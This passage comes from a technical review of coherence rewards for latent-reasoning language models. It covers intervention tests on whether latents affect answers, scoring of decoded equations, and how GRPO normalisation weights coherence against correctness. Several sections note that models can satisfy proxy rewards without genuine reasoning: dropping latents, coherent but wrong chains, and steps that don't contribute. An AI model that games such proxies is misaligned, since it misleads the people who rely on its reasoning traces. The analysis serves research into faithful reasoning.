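| ProsQA | CODI | 0.0 | +0.2 |

On arithmetic, both models clearly used their latents. CODI even did worse with average latents than with none, which suggests that it used the average latents and that they led to wrong answers.

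The difference probably arises because these models can solve ProsQA while reading the question. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* also used the same data to train models that could answer directly, with written steps, or with latents. On the logic puzzles, Coconut models scored the same with latents as without them. Their advantage over ordinary models therefore seems to come from the training data rather than from the latents they produce when answering.

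The effect also depends on the model. With Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, replacing the latents with average ones lowered CODI's accuracy by 25.0 points but Coconut's by only 5.8. This Coconut model needed, on average, only about one of its six latents to reach its final answer. ATP-Latent's latents may also have little effect, since it starts from the same Llama model and uses Coconut's staged training. Its decoder loss might make the latents more important, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

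Deleting latents can overstate or understate their influence on the answer. Aswal and colleagues trained one Coconut model with the training stages partly mixed up, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when they deleted its latents. Perhaps the model wrote out the steps instead, as it had practised in some stages. On ProsQA, deletion had no effect on ordinary Coconut. But strongly amplifying the parts of each latent to which the training loss was most sensitive changed more answers than amplifying random parts did. Latents can therefore influence an answer without being necessary for it.

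### How reliably can anyone read the latents?

The most favourable evidence also comes from arithmetic. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* took the ten most likely words for each latent and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known correct solution. It treated numbers from the question as already available. The search found a complete solution for 65–93% of the problems the models got right and 24–36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, so most of the matches were not coincidences.

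The search found longer solutions less often. For Coconut with GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. The search also ignored operators, because the most likely words rarely included them. A decoder that outputs whole equations may therefore have to infer the plus and minus signs from the numbers.

The same study tested decoded steps by changing the question. If a latent seems to hold "16 − 3 = 13", then changing 3 to 5 in the question should change the latent's number to 11. For Coconut with GPT-2, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correctly answered problems, and all three in 67%. This is good evidence that the latents track the calculation, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on them, since changing the question could affect the answer without going through the latents.

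Aswal and colleagues illustrate this concern with a control model that replaces latents with fixed "pause" tokens, which allow extra computation but don't feed the model's hidden state back in. Correct intermediate results were readable at these positions more often than in CODI. Readable results are therefore not evidence that a model reasons by passing latents from one step to the next.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to showing that latents shape the answer. Removing early latents often changed the answer, and transplanting latents from another question pushed the model towards that question's answer. Moving latents towards a chosen answer changed the model's answer in 21.5% of cases. The paper concludes that latents are compressed but faithful versions of reasoning steps. The interventions support the claim that latents influence answers, but moving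 a latent towards an answer is easier than changing one step and getting the result that the changed step implies.

### Image models and the attention reward

Some models that answer questions about images produce latents meant to hold visual details that are hard to put into words. *Leveraging Latent Visual Reasoning in Silence* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Monet and LVR, and found that replacing the latents with noise reduced accuracy only slightly, while removing them often improved it. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one intervention that made the latents uninformative. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that removing LVR's latents, swapping them or corrupting them with noise changed accuracy by at most one point. It attributes this to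 the model getting the information it needs directly from the image.

Reinforcement learning made latents even rarer in Monet, which can answer with or without them. Zhu and colleagues compared its released versions from before and after reinforcement learning and found that the share of responses with latents fell from 36.1% to 10.0% on one set of questions and from 69.2% to 55.0% on another. The share also fell during their own training run. An outcome reward provides no incentive to keep latents that don't improve the answer. ATP-Latent always reasons in latents, so a similar trend there might appear as shorter chains or as latents that affect the answer less.

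The first reward tried was for latents being necessary. For each response with latents, the model answered again without them. The reward was 1 if only the response with latents was correct, −½ if the response without them was correct, and 0 if both were wrong. The model dropped its latents even faster, but this reward can penalise useful latents. If latents correct a wrong answer on 20% of questions, never do harm, and make no difference on the 60% that the model gets right anyway, the average reward is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

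Their main proposal rewards attention instead. Attention weights control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The reward is

$$R_A = \frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{j \in T_t}\sum_{k \in T_L} A_{j,k},$$

where $T_L$ is the set of latents, $T_t$ is the set of text tokens after them, and $A_{j,k}$ is the attention that token *j* pays to latent *k* in the model's first layer. If three text tokens give 10%, 20% and 6% of their attention to the latents, the reward is 0.12. A response without latents gets zero. Zhu and colleagues add this to a reward for correctness and format.

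With the attention reward, attention to the latents rose to about seven times its level under ordinary reinforcement learning. On V*, a test of finding small details in images, Monet scored 80.1% before reinforcement learning, 81.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 85.3% with the attention reward. On MathVista, which tests maths with images, the scores were 60.5%, 59.9% and 67.9% in the same order. But the earlier necessity reward reached 71.3% on MathVista, so the gain there may have little to do with attention.

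By the end of training, the model with the attention reward had stopped producing latents. Zhu and colleagues argue that the latents helped it learn and then became unnecessary. In support, they found that training with random latents gave scores 3.2 points lower on average.

A coherence reward scores the content of a model's latents, whether or not the model uses them. The attention reward encourages the model to use its latents regardless of their content, but attention is only a rough proxy for use, and Aswal and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of how a model reasons. Even with this reward, interventions are still needed to check whether the latents affect the answer. For instance, *LUT* (2026) trains an image model specifically to make its latents useful, yet blocking the answer's access to them lowered scores by only 1.81 points on average.

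### What a coherence score means when the tests fail

If deleting or swapping the latents changes almost no answers, the coherence score describes steps that the model barely uses to produce its answer. The decoded chain may still end in 18 and match the answer, because the latents and the answer both depend on the question. Rewarding coherence could even raise accuracy, since the same parameters produce the latents and the answer, but that gain would not show that the model had reasoned more consistently to reach its answer.

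If deleting latents lowers accuracy but edits don't have the predicted effect, the latents affect the answer in some way that the decoded text doesn't capture. The score may then reflect the decoder more than the reasoning.

A model may also pass on some questions and fail on others. Its coherence score is then evidence about its reasoning only on the kinds of question where the answer changes to match the edits. For ATP-Latent, these are most likely problems with several calculations that the model can't solve while reading the question.

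## Scoring decoded steps for agreement

ATP-Latent's coherence score is the share of decoded equations whose result appears again, either on the left side of a later equation or as the final answer. In a clean solution to the egg problem, for example, the 13 from "16 − 3 = 13" reappears in "13 − 4 = 9".

### The formula on the egg problem

With one term for each decoded step, the formula that Zheng and Lee print is

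$$R_{\text{Coh}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{RHS}(R'_i) \in S\big], \qquad S = \text{LHS}(R'_1 \cup \dots \cup R'_n \cup A),$$

where $R'_i$ is the *i*-th of *n* decoded steps and *A* is the answer. RHS is the number to the right of the equals sign, and LHS collects the numbers to the left. The answer counts as a left side. Each term is 1 if the step's result is in *S* and 0 if it isn't.

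The formula is looser than the rule as Zheng and Lee describe it in words. In their description, a result has to reappear in the *following* steps or the answer, but *S* contains the left sides of all the steps, including earlier ones. The difference matters for one of these chains:

| Decoded steps | Answer | Score by the description | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
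| 16 − 3 = 13; 12 − 4 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16 | 18 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 24 | 24 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

In the chain whose second step starts from 12, the 8 reappears but the 13 does not. The last result, 16, doesn't match the answer of 18, so only one of the three equations passes under the description. Under the formula, the 16 also passes because the first equation starts with 16 eggs, even though that number is unrelated to the final $16.

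The description gives the better rule, since a step can only use results that come before it. The formula even accepts "18 × 1 = 18" without any other step, because 18 also appears on the left side of the equation. The paper does not specify which version the experiments used. The scores below use the description's rule.

The chain that ends in 24 gets full marks either way, but it is wrong because it leaves out the three eggs that Janet eats for breakfast.

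ATP-Latent's decoder also outputs empty strings for latents beyond the end of a solution. A program has to leave these out of *n*, or a clean three-step solution followed by one empty step would score 3/4.

### Errors on honest reasoning

The score doesn't depend on a reference solution, which is one of its strengths. The chain "3 + 4 = 7; 16 − 7 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18" takes a different route from the clean solution above and also scores 3/3.

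But the score can be wrong even when the model hasn't been trained to raise it. Grade-school problems use small whole numbers, so some matches are coincidences. Suppose a model puts a pointless step, "16 − 12 = 4", before the clean solution. The 4 matches the four eggs in "13 − 4 = 9", so the chain scores 4/4.

Valid steps can also fail. If the model works out "3 + 4 = 7" but then subtracts 3 and 4 separately, it never uses the 7, and the chain scores 3/4. If it finishes the clean solution and then checks it with "18 ÷ 2 = 9", the chain also scores 3/4, because nothing follows the check.

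An exact comparison also fails when one step gives a number and the next writes it in a different form, such as 0.5 and 1/2 or 1,000 and 1000. Converting everything to numbers and allowing a small tolerance for rounding fixes most of these cases. Decoding errors also lower the score. If the decoder outputs "13 − 4 = 8" where the latents held a 9, the clean solution's score drops to 2/3.

The rule also doesn't check that each input has a source, only that each result has a use. The chain "13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18" scores 2/2, although no step produces the 13. Lee and Hockenmaier's definition of coherence does cover inputs, since it requires earlier steps to supply what a later step needs.

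### Adding an arithmetic check

The score doesn't require an equation to be true. A program could easily add this requirement by counting a step only if its result reappears and its left side equals its right side. It could also require every number on the left to come from the question or an earlier result, and neither check needs labels.

| Decoded steps | Answer | Matching only | With arithmetic check | With arithmetic and source checks |
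|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 12 − 4 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16 | 18 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| 16 − 3 = 12; 12 − 4 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 24 | 24 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

The arithmetic check catches the chain with 16 − 3 = 12 and changes nothing else. It takes little compute and seems worth having, provided it allows for rounding in steps like "10 ÷ 3 = 3.33".

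The source check catches more errors but can also penalize valid steps, because questions may spell out numbers as "three", "half" or "a dozen", and solutions may use facts the question doesn't mention, such as seven days in a week. It also penalizes a model that skips an easy subtraction and starts from 13, perhaps unfairly.

No check in the table catches the chain that omits breakfast. Requiring the solution to use every number in the question would catch it, but would also penalise correct solutions to questions that contain irrelevant numbers. To find this error reliably, a scorer has to be able to tell which numbers are relevant to the question.

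### Does coherence go with correct answers?

Zheng and Lee compared the coherence of correct and incorrect samples before starting reinforcement learning. The samples were answers from the model produced by the supervised stage, to the training questions set aside for reinforcement learning. They normalised the coherence scores within each question's group of samples, as GRPO does with rewards. The average normalised score was 0.26 for correct samples and −0.33 for incorrect ones.

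The four invented egg samples from the first section show how the calculation works:

| Steps | Answer | Coherence | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18 | 18 | 3/3 | +0.90 |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 2 = 24 | 18 | 1/3 | −1.51 |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 13 × 2 = 26 | 26 | 2/2 | +0.90 |
| 16 − 3 = 13; 15 − 4 = 11; 11 × 2 = 22 | 22 | 2/3 | −0.30 |

Here the two correct samples average −0.30 and the two incorrect ones +0.30, so rewarding coherence would favour the wrong answers. Zheng and Lee's result means that such groups are not typical of their model.

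The normalisation makes the result more convincing than a plain comparison, in which coherence might look informative only because easy questions produce both tidier steps and more correct answers. If every sample for a question is correct, the normalised scores for that question average zero, so the gap comes entirely from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

Still, a gap of 0.59 standard deviations leaves a lot of overlap between correct and incorrect samples. Part of the gap may come from the last step alone, because the score includes whether the final result matches the answer. Scoring only the agreement among the steps would show how much the rest of the chain contributes.

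It is also unclear why coherence is linked to accuracy. Zheng and Lee suggest that consistent decoded steps show that the latents take part in the reasoning. Alternatively, the decoder may work best on latents like those in its training data, and the model may tend to answer correctly on the same familiar problems and solution paths. Coherence would then correlate with accuracy even if the latents had no effect on the answer. Only interventions like those described in the previous section can distinguish these explanations.

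The test is also more relevant to the version of ATP-Latent in which coherence replaces the correctness reward. There, coherence has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the test shows that it does so to some extent. In the main version, only correct samples receive the coherence bonus, so the bonus ranks correct samples against one another. The averages don't show whether a more coherent correct sample reflects better reasoning than a less coherent one. They also describe a model that had not yet trained on the coherence score, and training could weaken the link between coherence and correctness.

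### Likelihood of the answer given the steps

One can also measure how strongly the steps support an answer, instead of matching numbers. A language model receives the question and the steps, and the score is the probability it then assigns to the answer. A model that follows the steps should assign 18 a high probability after the clean solution and a low one after steps that end in 24.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several rewards of this type on written reasoning, all of which use the reference answer from the dataset. These rewards take little compute because the model processes the reference answer in a single pass and doesn't have to generate an answer.

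*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, which rewards a chain of steps with the plain probability that the model would produce the reference answer after it. On average, this gives the same reward as sampling an answer and checking it, with less noise. For long answers, however, the reward is close to zero for every chain of steps, so the model can't learn which was better. A 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The logarithm of that probability is about −10.5, and it still changes noticeably when the steps improve.

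Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that only log-probability rewards worked well both on short, checkable answers and on long ones such as proofs. These rewards also shortened the reasoning at first. The length recovered on checkable maths problems, but the reasoning stayed very short on long answers, where the models performed about as well as models that had learned to answer directly. A likelihood can therefore be high because the steps support the answer, or because the model no longer needs any steps.

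If the model in training computes the likelihood, the standard shifts as the model changes, so *GRPO-CARE* (2025) uses a slowly updated reference model. Scoring the model's own answer instead of the reference answer would remove the need for labels, but the egg chain that ends in 26 would then score well whenever the model assigns 26 a high probability.

With latent reasoning, this score doesn't need a decoder, since the model can compute the probability of an answer directly from its latents. This avoids decoding errors, but the score doesn't measure whether the individual steps agree.

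### Answering again from the steps

A stricter test is to have a model produce a new answer from the reasoning steps. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* applies this test to latent reasoning by giving a frozen model the question and the decoded steps. The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the correct one, so this method needs answer labels, while ATP-Latent's score does not.

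Having a second model work out the answer from the decoded steps tolerates messy text better than equation matching does. One example question asks about Eliza's pay, with overtime after 40 hours. In the decoded text, her name becomes Ethan, the phrase "extra comic pays" appears, and the last step is "400+60 left", without an equals sign. The reasoning model still answered 460, which was correct, and a second model could probably get the same answer from the text. But the second model is also given the question, so it might ignore the steps and solve the problem itself. The steps would then be rewarded without having contributed to its answer.

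Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, deal with this by measuring how much the steps help. In their system, TraceLift, one model writes the reasoning and a frozen model, the executor, produces the answer. The executor tries each problem *K* times with the reasoning and *K* times without it. The uplift is

$$u = \hat{p}_{\text{with}} - \hat{p}_{\text{without}},$$

the difference between the two success rates. If the executor solves the egg problem in three attempts out of three with the steps and one out of three without, the uplift is 0.67. If it always succeeds without help, even perfect steps get zero, so the measure is uninformative on easy questions.

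Scoring with repeated attempts takes a lot of compute. With *K* = 3 and eight chains for one question, the executor has to run 24 times with reasoning and at least three times without. More attempts did not reliably improve results. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on four sets of programming problems was 53.8% with *K* = 1, 54.9% with *K* = 3 and 53.2% with *K* = 5.

TraceLift multiplies the uplift by a quality score from a second trained model, which rates how sound the reasoning looks. In the same experiments, rewarding only successful programs gave an average of 52.3%. Adding the quality score without the uplift lowered this to 51.6%, while adding both raised it to 54.9%. The differences are small, but they suggest that sound-looking reasoning isn't necessarily useful to the model that acts on it.

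Multiple-choice questions allow a check that needs less computation. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and has the same model answer again. After supervised training, the model gave the same answer only 31.4% of the time on MMVU, a set of questions about videos, and 5.9% on another set, TempCompass. The paper attributes this to reasoning that ends with phrases like "thus the answer is (C)", which point to the wrong option once the order changes. A low score can therefore reflect the wording of the conclusion more than any fault in the reasoning before it.

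### Using a judge model

A judge model reads the steps and the answer and decides whether they agree. This method handles ordinary language, different number formats and side calculations, which cause trouble for equation matching. It requires one more model call per sample but, in principle, doesn't need the true answer.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in this way to evaluate their models. It judged the reasoning and answer consistent in 82.3% of MMVU cases before outcome-based reinforcement learning and 79.7% after. Human experts rated 50 cases from the same set and found 86% consistent before and 82% after, a drop of two cases. Their ratings give some support to the overall rate GPT-4o-mini reported, but very little to a change of a few points.

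Judges can make reasoning errors, and smooth writing may sway them. Han and colleagues try to prevent this in their quality model by training it on flawed solutions. They took 3,000 grade-school maths problems and had a language model add errors to the correct reasoning, such as using the wrong operation or dropping a condition. They instructed it to write an "internally coherent but mathematically incorrect" solution, with the later calculations updated to fit the error. Forgetting Janet's breakfast is an error of this kind. ATP-Latent's score would give many of these solutions full marks, while a model trained on them can learn to compare the steps with the question. However, this training requires another language model to label the examples, and any errors in its labels carry over to the quality model.

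| Method | Extra work per sample | Needs the true answer? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching equations | Decoding, then a trivial program | No | Consistent but wrong chains pass |
| Likelihood of the answer | One pass over the answer | Yes, in the systems above | The model may not need the steps |
| Answering again | One or more new answers | Yes, in the systems above | The second model may solve the problem itself |
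| Judge model | One call to another model | No | The judge may be wrong or swayed by fluent text |

Matching with an arithmetic check is a sensible default for ATP-Latent's equations because it takes so little compute. Running a judge or a second solver on a small sample would show how often matching scores a step incorrectly.

### Beyond equations

Zheng and Lee leave natural language and complex mathematical notation to future work. Their score can't be used there unchanged, because a sentence such as "Janet sells nine eggs" has no result to look for in the next step. A scorer would need to check entailment, meaning whether a statement must be true if the question and the earlier steps are true.

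Formal logic offers one way to do this. For the egg problem, a program could record that Janet sets aside 3 eggs and 4 eggs out of 16 and sells the rest. The statement "Janet sells 12 eggs" would contradict this record, revealing that the 3 breakfast eggs were not subtracted. The equation "16 − 4 = 12" would not contradict it, because the equation is true and doesn't specify what the 12 stands for. ATP-Latent's decoder would therefore have to name quantities as well as calculate with them.

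*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies such a check to written reasoning. A language model translates each step into logic, and a solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true) tests it against earlier statements. If the step neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the language model looks for missing premises in the source text or common sense, and a judge model can assess whether those premises are acceptable. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, if no premises support it, or if the language model can't translate it.

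| Task | Chains that pass | Correct answers among chains that pass | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Chains that pass the check are more often right, though only slightly so on the biomedical questions. But many chains with correct answers fail. On tax law, only 13.2% of all chains both passed and reached the right answer, so about five in six correct answers failed the check. Using the check as an all-or-nothing reward would discourage a great deal of correct work. Rewarding the share of steps that pass would penalize these correct chains less.

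Even a step that passes may contribute nothing. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, train models on logic puzzles with a solver-based reward, and their definitions separate several properties that ATP-Latent's score runs together:

- A step is valid if it follows from the puzzle's clues and rules without contradicting them.
- It is tautological if it follows from the general rules alone, such as "each house has one colour".
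- It is novel if it is valid, not tautological, not a restatement of a clue, and not already implied by earlier steps.
- It is contradictory if it can't be true together with the clues, the rules and the earlier steps.
- The chain is consistent with the final solution if the rules, the steps and the solution can all be true at once.

Consistency with the solution is a weak requirement, since an empty chain is consistent with any solution that obeys the rules. Rewarding novelty encourages steps that add something new. When Ali and colleagues removed the novelty reward but kept those for correct answers, for consistency and for avoiding contradictions, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ZebraLogic puzzles fell from 73.7% to 61.4%, below the 67.3% it reached with an outcome reward. On solved puzzles, 98% of its steps were still valid, but it used an average of 35 steps instead of 22.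 Adding a reward for agreement can therefore make a model less accurate than rewarding correct answers alone, although on law-school admission questions the version without the novelty reward scored 67.4%, slightly above the 66.5% from an outcome reward. ATP-Latent's score doesn't measure novelty, so if a chain repeats "16 − 3 = 13" before moving on, both copies pass.

Solver checks also depend on how the question is translated. In Ali and colleagues' system, the model in training writes the formal clues, and the solver tests the steps against them. The program checks that the clues are compatible and lead to a single answer, but a misread clue can satisfy both conditions. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses a separate model to translate each step as the reasoning proceeds, retries when the solver can't parse the result, and has a judge check whether the context supports the explanations. This removes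 some errors, but a solver can only test the statements it receives. If the translation of the egg problem leaves out breakfast, the solver accepts "Janet sells 12 eggs" as a valid deduction.

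## Weighting coherence against correctness

A coherence reward has to be weighted against the reward for a correct answer. If coherence counts for too much, a model can earn more for a coherent wrong solution than for a less coherent correct one. ATP-Latent gives coherence a weight of only 0.1, but GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which cancels that weight when every answer in the group is correct.

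### ATP-Latent's gated reward

Zheng and Lee give each sample the reward

$$f = (1 + 0.1\,R_{\text{Coh}})\,R_{\text{Correct}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{Format}}.$$

$R_{\text{Correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $R_{\text{Coh}}$ is the coherence score, between 0 and 1. $R_{\text{Format}}$ is 1 if the model outputs the marker that should introduce its answer. Gating multiplies the coherence term by zero when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer earns nothing for coherence.

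Suppose a group has four well-formatted samples, each either fully coherent or fully incoherent:

| Sample | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, coherent | 1.6 | +1.09 |
| Correct, incoherent | 1.5 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, coherent | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, incoherent | 0.5 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.526. Coherence separates the two correct samples by 0.19, while correctness separates the incoherent correct sample from the wrong ones by 1.90. In this group, coherence counts for about a tenth as much as correctness.

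The format reward is the same for all four samples, so subtracting the mean removes it. A sample without the marker would lose 0.5, which is five times the largest possible coherence bonus.

### Other ways to combine the scores

A plain sum adds the coherence score whether or not the answer is right. A sparse bonus gives a fixed amount to correct samples whose coherence is at least about average for the correct samples in the group. Exclusion drops incoherent samples from the update and compares the rest with one another. Here are the advantages for the same four samples:

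| Rule | Correct, coherent | Correct, incoherent | Wrong, coherent | Wrong, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, weight 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Plain sum, weight 0.1 | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Plain sum, weight 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Sparse bonus of 0.5 | +1.35 | +0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Exclusion | +1.00 | no update | −1.00 | no update |

If the correctness and coherence rewards are simply added, with a weight of 1 on coherence, an incoherent correct sample gets no more reward than a coherent wrong one. With a higher weight, it gets less. Gating the coherence reward on correctness avoids this at any weight, because a correct sample always gets more reward than an equally well-formatted wrong one.

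The difference is larger when every answer in a group is wrong. A plain sum then rewards the most coherent wrong answers, such as the egg solution that leaves out breakfast. With a gate, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

But a gate also ignores a common kind of inconsistency, in which correct reasoning is followed by a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues found this in 18.4% of the answers that Video-R1-7B, a model trained with GRPO, gave to the video questions in MMVU. They found flawed reasoning followed by a correct answer in only 2.5%. A gated reward treats an answer that contradicts correct reasoning like any other wrong answer, so it discourages the reasoning along with the final mistake.

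Exclusion is a hard constraint, because an incoherent sample gets no reward, however good its answer. The other rules are soft constraints, which let a model trade coherence for something else. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) converts a hard constraint into a soft one. It starts with the problem of maximising accuracy while keeping average consistency above a threshold. It then replaces the threshold with a weighted consistency term in the reward, so higher accuracy can make up for lower consistency.

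Excluding incoherent samples stops training from reinforcing them but doesn't make them less likely. If all four answers are correct and two are incoherent, the remaining two have equal rewards, so training on them changes nothing. Exclusion also discards good samples when the coherence check is wrong. A rule as strict as VeriCoT's logic check would have discarded most of the correct answers on tax law. *Latent-GRPO* masks invalid samples in this way, and a strict rule is easier to justify there.

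### When every answer is correct

Now suppose the model gets all four answers right and two of the samples are coherent. ATP-Latent's rewards are 1.6, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5. The mean is 1.55 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the coherent samples get an advantage of +1 and the incoherent ones get −1.

A weight of 0.001 would give exactly the same result. Write *w* for the weight, $c_i$ for a sample's coherence score, $\bar{c}$ for the group's mean score and $\sigma_c$ for its standard deviation. When every answer is correct and well formatted, the advantage is

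$$A_i = \frac{(1.5 + w c_i) - (1.5 + w\bar{c})}{w\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c},$$

and *w* has disappeared. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same result for any small extra reward in a group whose answers all agree. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. That matters only when the weighted differences in coherence are about as tiny.

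The size of the difference in coherence cancels too. *CONCUR* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct responses, seven with the same extra score and one with slightly less. The lower one gets an advantage of about −2.47, however small the gap is. In a group with four correct and four wrong responses, a wrong response gets about −0.94 if the correct ones all earn the same bonus. A correct answer to one question can therefore be penalized more than a wrong answer to another.

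Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as a model improves. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, a group of eight answers has a 0.4% chance of being all correct. At 90% accuracy the chance is 43%, and at 95% it is 66%. Coherence therefore gains influence during training even though its weight stays the same.

### How soft is the constraint?

Zheng and Lee describe the coherence reward as a soft constraint on the latent tokens. This is accurate in that the reward excludes nothing, and a correct sample still scores higher than a wrong one in the same group. But the weight of 0.1 does not reliably indicate how much incoherence lowers a sample's advantage. The reduction is 0.19 in the mixed group above and 2 in the all-correct group, where an incoherent correct sample gets the same advantage of −1 as a wrong sample in an evenly split group.

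It is reasonable to use coherence to rank correct samples. When every sample in a group is correct, an outcome reward gives the model no learning signal, but a coherence reward can still rank the samples without competing with correctness. Zheng and Lee attribute the benefit of the coherence reward to reweighting the correct samples.

Errors in the coherence score also affect the advantages at full strength. Suppose three samples give the clean solution to the egg problem and score 3/3, while a fourth adds the check "18 ÷ 2 = 9", which lowers its score to 3/4. The first three get a reward of 1.6 and the fourth gets 1.575, so their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, the same as GRPO would assign if the fourth answer were wrong. A single decoding error could have the same effect.

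### Dropping the division

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the all-correct group, the advantages become +0.05 and −0.05. In the mixed group, they become +0.575, +0.475, −0.525 and −0.525. The coherence weight then has the same effect in every group, giving a fully coherent correct sample an advantage 0.1 higher than a fully incoherent correct one.

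*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed removing the division for a different reason: it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The change is part of a method called Dr. GRPO. Lee, who wrote the ATP-Latent paper with Zheng, also co-wrote the Dr. GRPO paper, but the GRPO formula in the ATP-Latent paper keeps the division.

The choice between the standard method and Dr. GRPO may not matter much with outcome rewards alone. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. The standard method reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The difference between the methods was about as large as the variation between runs.

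The division can matter more with graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that, after the division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its tests on open-ended tasks, replacing the division with a fixed scaling factor led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. This result is probably the more relevant one for ATP-Latent, whose score is also graded.

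But the division can also help a small reward affect training. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. With standard GRPO, 76.3% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, and average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format signal may have been too weak without rescaling. A coherence bonus of at most 0.1 could be too weak for the same reason.

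Liu and colleagues' own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them up. It then rescales the totals across the training batch. In the all-correct group, correctness contributes zero and coherence contributes +0.1 or −0.1 before the final rescaling, so coherence keeps its lower weight. On the tool-calling task, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format. However, it still treats a tiny gap in coherence the same as a large one, although the weight reduces the effect of both.

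Another option is to discard groups in which every answer is correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes how DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. A coherence bonus usually makes the standard deviation positive, so a filter on the total reward would keep the all-correct groups. A filter on correctness alone would remove them, even though only coherence can distinguish good samples from bad ones in these groups.

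### Lower the weight or add a gate?

Liu and colleagues compared these two approaches for another secondary goal, short answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition maths and rewarded responses of up to 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the models learned to keep their answers short, but this reduced correctness. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often on AIME, a difficult maths exam, only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

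Gating, which gives the length reward only to correct answers, had a larger effect. With standard GRPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the length limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points on two easier test sets. With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the limit. Coherence, like length, seems likely to be easier to improve than correctness if its score only checks for matching numbers. In that case, gating the coherence reward should be safer than giving it a small weight.

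Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) show in *OS-Oracle* that a coherence reward can be effective even with a small weight in a plain sum. Their model reviews the actions of computer-using agents by writing a reason and then answering yes or no to whether the action is correct. When trained with ordinary GRPO, the model sometimes gave a reason that supported the action and then answered "no". They therefore used a reward with weights of 0.9 for accuracy, 0.05 for format and 0.05 for agreement between reason and verdict.

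Agreement rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy went from 66.1% to 65.3%, a difference of about six of the 738 test cases. The reward used the same measure of agreement, which counts words such as "valid" and "incorrect" in the reason and uses another model only to break ties. Some of the rise in agreement could therefore come from clearer wording instead of better reasoning.

### GRPO-CARE's sparse bonus

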